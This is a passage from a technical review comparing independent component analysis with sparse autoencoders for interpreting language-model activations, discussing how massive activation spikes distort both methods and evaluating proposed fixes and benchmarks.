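They also show that whitening with the ordinary covariance matrix can work surprisingly well. Even when the variance is infinite, it tends to make the mixing directions perpendicular, because the products of different independent sources average out while the squares of each source do not. However, it scales the directions very unevenly. In a test with ten sources, two of them very heavy-tailed, the most stretched direction was 290 to 580 times as long as the least stretched after covariance whitening,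 compared with 18 to 28 times for the centroid body. These results support the earlier conclusion that an independent spike need not ruin the directions of other features, although it can cause numerical problems.

This theory isn't strictly necessary for massive activations, since a spike of limited height has finite variance. But Gaussian damping works well on them in high dimensions, where it leaves clean features almost unchanged. Whitened activations in 4,096 dimensions have a squared length of about 4,096, and damping at the 25% setting keeps three quarters of them. Switching on a clean feature with p = 0.01 adds about 99 to the squared length, which lowers the probability of keeping the token only from 75% to about 74.5%.

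How well damping removes the spike depends on the whitening. After covariance whitening, a spike that occurs on one token in 4,096 only doubles the token's squared length, so damping still keeps 56% of the spike tokens. After whitening that excludes the spike tokens, they lie so far out that damping removes nearly all of them, but a simple length cutoff would then do much the same thing with less computation. The centroid body requires a lot of computation, because even the faster version solves a separate optimisation problem for each sample, with one unknown per sample in the dataset. With a million tokens, it would probably have to use a small subset.

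### Convergence without robustness

*Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (Zarzoso and Comon, 2010) presents RobustICA, whose name refers mainly to reliable convergence rather than resistance to outliers. At each update, the algorithm solves a fourth-degree polynomial to find the step size that gives the highest kurtosis along the current search direction. This helps it escape saddle points and poor local optima. It still uses kurtosis, the contrast most sensitive to outliers, and Zarzoso and Comon suggest substituting a more robust estimate of kurtosis when outliers are present.

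It could still be relevant to the convergence table. Liu and Han report that a few slow or oscillating components often stop a whole layer from meeting the strict rule. If poor step sizes cause the oscillation, a better optimiser might fix it without scaling. But faster convergence on raw activations would not make the components more accurate, because the spike would still distort the whitening.

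Scaling to unit length seems to be the only remedy in this section that anyone has tested with ICA on a language model's activations. Liu and Han list objectives designed for heavy tails as future work. A simpler experiment would be to rerun their million-token fits after deleting only the longest activations or capping their lengths. If either change raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to about 8, the spikes would be the likely cause of the failures, and there would be little reason to rescale every other token.

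## How the same outliers distort sparse autoencoders

Massive activations also disturb SAEs, even though SAEs have no whitening step or contrast function. An SAE is trained on squared error, and a few enormous values can supply nearly all of the variance it has to explain. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured the effect in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They trained SAEs on the middle layer of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, and the TopK rule kept at most 64 entries active per token. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds.

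### A score that mostly measures one direction

The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Let w be the share of variance along PC1, the first principal component, which in these models is roughly the direction of the spike. Squared errors along PC1 and perpendicular to it add up, so

unexplained in total = w × (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and Delisle and Tan found that less than 0.3% of the total error lies along it. The total score therefore understates the relative error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the total variance.

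In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, which makes the factor about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, but the 0.037% they miss amounts to 33% of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still explain 99.89% of the total.

The table gives the results on held-out text for every model except Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
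|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

By the total score, the Qwen SAEs are the best of the nine. Outside PC1 they are the worst.

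These shares depend on chunk length because first-token spikes are more common in short chunks. Delisle and Tan truncated paragraphs at 128 tokens. When they evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1's share fell from 88% with 128-token chunks to 33% with 2,049-token chunks, and the understatement fell from a factor of 8.1 to 1.5. Training on long contexts may therefore make the problem much milder in models that spike only a few times per chunk. Among other published SAEs, the median factor was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 (Google's SAEs for Gemma 3) and at most 1.05 for Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

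### Many ways to rebuild the same spike

TopK limits how many entries are active but not how large they are. Suppose the spike has height 1,000 along PC1, and call that direction v. One dictionary entry along v with strength 1,000 rebuilds it exactly. So do two entries that lie 60 degrees either side of v, in the plane of v and some perpendicular direction u:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u
d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

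When d₁ and d₂ each have strength 1,000, their u parts cancel and the sum is 1,000v. An SAE trained with another seed could use a different perpendicular direction in place of u. Its two entries would then have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with d₁ and d₂, below the 0.7 that counts as a match. Delisle and Tan prove that a spike on its own has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind.

Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts the next token. Setting d₁ to zero leaves 500v − 870u, which halves the spike and adds a large value along u, where the original activation had none. Each entry therefore looks vital, even though neither direction has meaning on its own.

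Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles in each model, about 1% of the active dictionary. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another seed. On the longest activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active entries were at least slightly aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, halving the number of active entries cut the number of tiles from 65 to 35, while doubling the dictionary size left 64 tiles.

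One experiment tested whether broken cancellation causes the damage by removing only the part of a feature's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the spike intact. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. For the 50 most important Qwen features, removing all the PC1 parts together did more than twice as much damage as removing all the perpendicular parts together. This is expected if the perpendicular parts normally cancel each other, because removing them together leaves little uncancelled.

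Four of the ten SAE dictionaries learned the simpler solution, with exactly one feature close to PC1, and that feature recurred with every seed. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which features active on many tokens form nearly opposite pairs and each pair reconstructs one direction.

### The most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan ranked the features of each SAE by importance and counted how many of the top 50 had a match in an SAE trained with another seed. The last two columns give the same figure after two repairs, which the next part describes.

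| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed before training | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
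| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features have no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This effect is confined to the top of the list, and the top 300 features are more likely than the dictionary's average to have a match in every model. Across the whole dictionary, important features are slightly more likely to recur, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features contribute the most.

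The two Gemma models, which have the lowest PC1 shares, do not have this problem. Neither does the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 recur. Pythia-70M, with a PC1 share of 82%, falls in between.

The ranking is partly a result of zeroing features. Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another value that the same feature takes when active. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features then recurred, with no change to the SAE. This may be because a spike has nearly the same height each time, so a tile's replacement value is close to the original. The replacement helped less in Pythia-1.4B, where only 27.5% recurred. Ignoring the first token when ranking features also raised GPT-2's figure, from 5.5% to 70%.

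The sparsity rule matters even more. An L1 penalty adds up the strengths, which gives 1,000 for the aligned entry in the example above and 2,000 for the pair. Delisle and Tan compared sparsity rules on eight models. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 in all eight, while TopK SAEs shared 10% or less in five.

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and the number of active entries changed by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, so the penalty did not simply merge the tiles into one aligned feature. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred across seeds. The penalty also needs tuning, since one of the same size left almost no features active in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients.

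### Removing PC1, or the features aligned with it

Delisle and Tan's main proposed fix is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The last step is essential because the model's predictions depend on the spike. Replacing the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

Removing PC1 before training raised the recurrence rate of the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% in every model where it had been lower than the rate for the whole dictionary. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Storing the PC1 coefficient effectively adds a 65th active entry. When the SAE used one fewer entry to compensate, removing PC1 kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. The removal had little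 effect on the rest of the dictionary, where 44% to 68% of features recurred either way.

A researcher with an existing SAE can instead exclude features aligned with PC1 from the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, which was 0.7% to 3.9% of active features. For choosing reproducible features, this works about as well as retraining, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction. The threshold is low enough that some features meet it by chance. In 512 dimensions, about 2.4% of random directions exceed it, which could account for more than half of the 3.9% excluded in Pythia-70M.

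### Normalising, filtering and whitening

Delisle and Tan also compared ways of preparing the activations. In the table, "loss" is the model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. All scores are for activations restored to their original scale.

| Preparation | GPT-2: unexplained outside PC1 | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: unexplained outside PC1 | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
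|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 13.7% | 4.11 | 32.3% | 2.50 |
| PC1 removed, 63 other entries | 13.4% | 4.12 | 20.2% | 2.47 |
| Each token normalised | 13.8% | 4.13 | 47.4% | 2.66 |
| Longest activations dropped from training | 7,687% | 5.32 | 25,329% | 2.87 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.14 | 19.6% | 2.46 |

Normalising each token, much as Liu and Han do for ICA, makes the score more accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the understatement factor is 10.9 on raw activations and 1.03 on the normalised activations the SAEs were built for. But normalising did not improve reconstruction in these tests, and made it much worse in Qwen-2.5-7B. A likely reason is that scaling a spike token back to its original length multiplies the SAE's error on it by the same large factor.

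Dropping the longest activations solves the problem only for the remaining tokens. The Qwen team did this for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for its own models, and reports that the extreme activations in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occur mostly on first tokens. The team gives no cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At the early and middle layers they tested in Qwen3-8B, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and reduced the understatement factor from 92–220 to about 1.03.

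The enormous errors in the table come from running such SAEs on spike tokens, which were left out of their training data. Anyone who filters in training should therefore pass the longest activations through unchanged when inserting the SAE into the model. On ordinary tokens, the filtered GPT-2 SAE was as good as the one with PC1 removed, but the filtered Qwen-2.5-7B SAE was worse than the standard one.

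Whitening lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's error outside PC1 by 39% but raised its total error to 2.4 times the standard value. To avoid dividing by tiny variances, Delisle and Tan add a constant equal to 0.01% of PC1's variance to the variance of every direction. In Qwen, that constant is about 320 times the average variance of the other directions, so their whitening resembles PC1 removal, mainly shrinking PC1 and doing little to equalise the rest.

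Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening, a step borrowed from ICA and classical sparse coding, on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whitening raised accuracy on sparse probing, which tests how well the best single feature predicts a labelled property of the text, from about 75% to 81% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but explained variance fell by about 5%. Whitening also improved ReLU SAEs on two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept, but made no significant difference to TopK SAEs on either. On one of these tests, the ReLU score rose by 372%, but only from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the 0.141 that TopK SAEs scored without whitening.

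Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a different kind of outlier, called outlier dimensions, which are large on every token. If a coordinate is always near 1,000, a feature with an initial weight of −0.01 on it starts at about −10, and ordinary variation of about 1 cannot raise it above zero. The ReLU then outputs zero, so the feature gets no gradient and may never recover. Subtracting the average activation prevents this, and ICA avoids the problem because this centring is its first step. The problem was worst in protein and vision models, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried.

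### Length in the encoder's score

Spike tokens are the extreme case of a more general problem, which is that features can be selected as active because a token's activation is long. This happens because an encoder scores each feature by an inner product, which is proportional to the activation's length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced this score with the cosine similarity multiplied by the length raised to a learned power. A power of 1 gives the usual inner product, and a power of 0 ignores length. In training on Qwen3-8B, the power settled at about 0.26.

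The change raised sparse probing accuracy from 67% to 81% at the same overall reconstruction quality. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, the standard SAE's output was on average 9.5 times as long as its input. Most of the standard SAE's features had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of the activity of these unmatched features fell on those tokens. Only about 1% of all tokens have massive activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The cosine SAE's advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 2B and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use a different kind of normalisation.

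### Are the repaired features more useful?

Removing PC1 did not produce a similar gain in probing. Across four text classification tasks, Delisle and Tan found that removing it changed the average accuracy of 20-feature probes by less than one percentage point in every model. With a single feature, the change ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.8. This is unsurprising, because PC1 carries little information about topic or sentiment and a probe can be built from other features. Whitening and cosine scoring also change how the SAE treats ordinary tokens, which may be why they helped more.

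To measure interpretability, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe a feature and another use the description to predict where the feature is active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With PC1 removed, the average score for the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.55 to 0.73, and scores also improved in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the other Pythia models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Llama's tiles are active almost only on the beginning-of-sequence token, which probably makes them easy to describe, so the higher score before PC1 was removed is not evidence that they are better features. Scores for randomly chosen features changed by about 0.03 at most.

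The clearest practical benefit of excluding the aligned features was in editing model behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five features selected from the top 50. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the aligned features raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, which has few misleading features at the top of its ranking, the rate was about 64% either way.

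### The same spike in ICA and in an SAE

In ICA, the outlier spike causes whitening to shrink the ordinary signal, then pulls the optimum of the contrast function toward itself. An SAE leaves the ordinary signal at its original size, but the spike dominates the loss, and the features that reconstruct it dominate the feature ranking.

FastICA should not produce tiles, because it requires uncorrelated scores, and dozens of tiles active on the same tokens would have strongly correlated ones. A frequent spike takes up a single component, which should point in nearly the same direction on every run, so a researcher can recognise it and set it aside. In an SAE, the tiles look like ordinary important features until someone compares them with PC1 or with the features learned from a second seed.

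Removing PC1 should also work as preprocessing for ICA. In GPT-2 Small, it would remove only one of 768 dimensions, along with most of the outliers' effect on the covariance matrix and the contrast function. Unlike scaling each token's activation vector to unit length, it would keep the mixture linear.

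## Tests of independent component analysis against sparse autoencoders

ICA is simplest to try on a language model's word embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it processes any context. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira did this in *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA* (2023). Musil and Mareček followed with *Exploring interpretability of independent components of word embeddings with automated word intruder test* (2024). In a word intruder test, the judge has to pick out the one word that doesn't score highly on a component from several that do. Liu and Han cite both papers as work in which ICA found interpretable components.

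They also fitted ICA to the embeddings of their own three models. In Qwen 3.5 2B Base, "king" and "queen" both score highly on a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also scores highly on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", and "king" on "Letter K". "Actress" also scores highly on "Woman, Female", but none of the five strongest components for "king" or "actor" is a male counterpart. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's, the traditional way to study such pairs, would hide this asymmetry.

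Embeddings are an easy case, though, because they don't contain massive activations, which arise in a model's early feed-forward blocks. They also show only how a model stores words, not what it computes from them.

### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared ICA with SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They also tested PCA, random directions and the residual stream's own coordinates. Their SAEs had 1,024 dictionary entries, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream. They scored 150 features from each method.

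1. Record the feature's strength on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments where the feature is strongest, and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the feature's strength on each token of ten new fragments. Five of these have high strengths and five are random.
4. Use the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths as the score.

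SAE features had much higher average scores than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4, the second to last, SAEs and ICA scored about the same, and in the last layer SAEs were hardly better than the other methods. Scores also varied widely within one dictionary. For example, the first five SAE features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

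ICA did best of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because interference from many other features is roughly Gaussian, so a real feature stands out by its heavy-tailed distribution. However, they found only a weak correlation between kurtosis and interpretability, which they give as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

An SAE feature has a threshold and is zero on most tokens, whereas an ICA component has a nonzero score on almost every token. This difference could have made SAE features easier to describe. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the strongest ICA components on each token, matching the average number of active features in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap between ICA and the SAE.

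Having more directions doesn't explain the SAEs' lead either, because SAEs with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. ICA's limit of d components, though important in theory, therefore had little to do with this result.

Liu and Han blame the implementation used in the 2023 comparison, which was the FastICA code in scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library. The code runs on a CPU and converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to only about 4 million activations, fewer than they used for PCA. That is still four times as many as Liu and Han used per layer, so a shortage of data is probably not the main problem. Outliers are a more likely cause. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounts for 82% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-70M, and FastICA often fails to converge on raw activations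 from GPT-2 Small. But Liu and Han did not repeat the 2023 test with their improved fits, so nobody knows how much ICA's score would have risen.

### Kurtosis and context

ICA components had higher excess kurtosis than SAE directions in Liu and Han's comparison, partly because the two methods were measured along different kinds of directions. ICA uses one set of directions to compute the components' scores and another to reconstruct the activation from those scores. Liu and Han measured ICA's kurtosis along the first set, which whitening has already adjusted to reduce interference. For SAEs, they used the decoder directions, which correspond to the second set. In the earlier example of 400 features in 100 dimensions, the same feature has an excess kurtosis of 4.3 along its own direction and 6.3 along its whitened one. The SAEs' encoder directions would have made a fairer comparison, since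 they are also used to compute scores.

They also measured how much context each component needs. For each component, they collected target tokens, usually about 20, where its score had the same sign as its strongest score and was more than half as large. They ran the model on each target token alone, then with the token before it, and so on up to 11 tokens in total. They counted the component as recovered once it was among the 15 strongest on the target token and had the right sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens this required.

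Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens to recover, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 across all components in the three models. For example, the "after" component in GPT-2 Small has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs one token. A component in Gemma 2 2B that responds to references back to one of two alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needs 8.6 tokens on average. There are clear exceptions, such as a component in Qwen 3.5 2B Base that seems to respond to a memorised string of code. Its excess kurtosis is 184, but 11 tokens were often not enough to recover it.

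This could explain why kurtosis is linked to interpretability. If a component responds to one word, its top examples all contain that word, so the pattern is easy to see. If it depends on something several sentences earlier, a short excerpt may not show the cause. However, the measurement cuts the text to one token, which puts that token in first position, where GPT-2 produces its most extreme activations. This could make some components look more dependent on context than they are.

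The correlation also suggests that ICA, because it searches for the least Gaussian directions, finds word detectors more easily than features that track a topic or an argument, which may matter more for understanding a model's behavior.

### Labelling 150 components

To test whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. An annotator read the strongest examples for each component and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it fitted.

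One component in GPT-2 Small, labeled "Gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence advising teammates in an online game when to fight and when to hold back, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about waiting for guests before dinner. This is better evidence for the label than a list of top examples, because the test could have shown the label to be wrong.

The results by model were:

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
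|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, and 85% (plus or minus about 6 percentage points of sampling error) received one with high confidence. About two thirds responded to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Others responded to sentence structures, topics, positions in the document or repetitions of earlier text.

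Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and the annotators were highly confident about only one of them. After whitening, FastICA has to return a full set of perpendicular components even if there are fewer clear features, and these ten seem to be there only to complete the set. This suggests that researchers could use kurtosis to decide which components to skip.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new prompts and rating the support for each label from 0 to 10. This expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partially supported, and rated 112 of the 127 at 8 or higher.

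The second check was not fully independent because the expert saw the original label before testing it. The expert could also suggest a more precise label, and some of the revisions were large. A component first labelled "Scientific research, Citation" was relabelled "scientific reference-title final period", yet the original label scored 9 out of 10. The original label suggests that the component represents a subject, while the revised one suggests that it detects a punctuation mark in a bibliography. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to remove the model's knowledge of science. Liu and Han call the labels working hypotheses.

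The audit's annotators also did not label SAE features or random directions under the same rules, so the 85% figure can't show whether ICA components are easier or harder to interpret than SAE features. A blind test that mixed all three would give much stronger evidence.

Labels for SAE features have similar problems. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, described one feature in Gemma 2 2B as positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han thought it tracked narratives about women, because the nearest ICA component did. In their test, the feature's strength was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty. Changing the subject to a man lowered it to 77, and changing his interests to cars, football and video games lowered it further, to about 41. Changing the interests had the larger effect, so even Liu and Han's label may be too simple.

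### Sparse probing

Liu and Han also used sparse probing on questions such as whether a news article is about world affairs. The test averages each feature's strength over the text, selects the k features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a linear classifier on those features alone. Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative side so that the classifier could select either side separately.

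They averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers per model. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, which builds a dictionary with much less training than an SAE needs. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA did better than small versions of Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes.

ICA's advantage over PCA shows the benefit of choosing directions by non-Gaussianity instead of variance, because the two methods start from the same covariance matrix and differ only by a rotation on whitened data. A linear classifier could do equally well with either full set of components, but ICA concentrates the useful information in fewer of them.

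A tie between ICA and SAEs is harder to interpret, because two methods can have similar sparse probing scores even if one recovers the true directions much better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests that Liu and Han used. On artificial data with known features, sparse probing scores rose with the quality of the SAE's directions, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 when probes used a single feature. But when probes used 16 features, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

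Chanin found that the most reliable of the tests was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. Running ICA on that version would be an easy improvement. However, ICA and SAEs are useful mostly for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, so probing accuracy is not the main reason to use either. Barez and colleagues point out that supervised methods often do better than SAEs when labelled examples of a concept exist.

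### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing a few features affects one concept without affecting others. It starts with a classifier for each class of text, such as each section of a newspaper. For each class, it sets the N most relevant features to zero and measures how much worse every classifier performs. A method scores well if removing its features harms the classifier for that class much more than the others.

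With small and medium values of N, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs in all three models. Removing a few ICA components greatly reduced the target classifier's accuracy with little effect on the others. As N grew, the SAEs caught up with ICA and sometimes overtook it. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. A full set of GPT-2 Small components has 1,536 component sides, so removing 500 features takes out about a third of them, which is bound to damage other classes. In an SAE with tens of thousands of entries, 500 features are a tiny fraction.

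ICA's early lead may also come from making larger edits. Removing an ICA component changes the activations on nearly every token, because its score is rarely zero, while removing an SAE feature changes them only on the minority of tokens where the feature is nonzero. An SAE may also split one topic across dozens of narrow features, so the first ten would cover only a small part of it. A fairer test would compare the methods after edits that change the activations by the same amount.

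Chanin's audit is a more serious problem for this result. He ran each test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
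| Perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 |

When the perturbation test removes 50 features, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. The test is therefore noisiest when it removes few features, which is where ICA leads. Noise alone probably doesn't explain a lead that appears in three models, but the test may also measure the wrong thing. On Chanin's artificial data, the rank correlation between the perturbation score and the quality of an SAE's directions was −0.03 when the test removed 10 features and 0.60 when it removed 500. On real activations, however, the scores at 50 or more features fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using this test at all.

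He audited only SAEs, so ICA scores could behave differently. Liu and Han cite his audit and say that the perturbation results should not be interpreted in isolation. That seems right, and it makes sparse probing the better evidence that ICA components are useful.

### How far the two methods agree

If ICA and SAEs both recover a model's features, some of their directions should coincide. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Most components had a moderate match, and this changed little across layers. They also listed the lowest, median and highest similarities among randomly sampled components from each model.

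| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.09 among 16,000 evenly spread directions. The typical ICA component is therefore far closer to an SAE feature than a random direction would be, though the worst matches are no better than chance. However, hardly any of the sampled components, and none of those from Qwen, would count as shared under the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used to compare SAEs.

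A component and its nearest SAE feature can both respond strongly to the same example even when their cosine similarity is low. The "after" component has a similarity of 0.44 with its nearest feature, which was the SAE's most active feature on the component's strongest example. But for the three components with the lowest similarities, the nearest feature was inactive on each component's strongest example.

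The similarity between two SAEs trained on the same layer would be a useful baseline. SAEs trained with different random seeds often disagree too, so some of the mismatch with ICA may come from the particular SAE that Liu and Han used. Agreement with several SAEs would be better evidence that a component is a real feature, particularly because ICA and SAEs have different objectives and fail in different ways.

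The methods also differ in how their scores change across a sentence. In a sentence about a woman depositing a check, one ICA component from GPT-2 was active on "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE features mostly peaked on single tokens. Liu and Han conclude that ICA components behave more like broad contextual factors. Part of this difference arises because an SAE sets weak values to zero, while ICA leaves them visible. Applying a threshold to the ICA scores would show how much of the difference remains.

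### Features of trained and random models

None of these tests shows that a component represents something the model learned. An ideal control would be a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings and others had random ones.

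For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one. The same language model then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated that feature. Features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores were much lower in another control, which replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise each time the token appeared.

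A random transformer still receives real text and gives each word the same embedding every time it occurs. A feature that responds to one word is therefore easy to find and describe, even though the model has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one token or a few. Only in trained models did features respond to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers.

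One suggestion is that text is already a sparse mixture of many features and that random layers largely preserve this structure. Multiplying by a random matrix W would preserve it because if x = As, then Wx = (WA)s, which has the same sources s but a different mixing matrix, WA.

ICA should be at least as vulnerable to this problem. Whitening and rotation undo any invertible linear map, so multiplying all the activations by a random invertible matrix leaves the ICA scores unchanged. A component for "after" could therefore appear in a random model because "after" is a fairly common word with its own embedding. Liu and Han did not run ICA on random models. More than a third of the components in their audit were word detectors, which may reflect the text more than the model.

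Components that depend on context are more convincing, because a random transformer seems unlikely to have a direction for referring back to one of two alternatives. Liu and Han also found that later layers contained more components that need several tokens of context, which resembles a pattern Heap and colleagues saw only in trained models. A direct test would be to fit ICA to randomised copies of GPT-2 Small and label the components from the trained and randomised models blind.

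*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a related control that randomises the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In others, the encoder or the decoder stays fixed at its random initial weights. On real activations, these restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing.

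These SAEs could still learn a lot under the 0.8 limit. A direction can stay within it and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, which is about 29 times the typical similarity between random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the small gaps mean that a method can match a trained SAE on these tests without learning the same features. ICA's competitive probing scores therefore don't show that it learns the same features as a trained SAE.

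### Cost and capacity

ICA takes much less compute to fit than an SAE. The table compares an ICA model that Liu and Han fitted to a layer of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes for the same model.

| | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | At most 2,304 | 73,728 |
| Tokens used | 1 million | 500 million |
| Numbers stored | At most 11 million | About 340 million |

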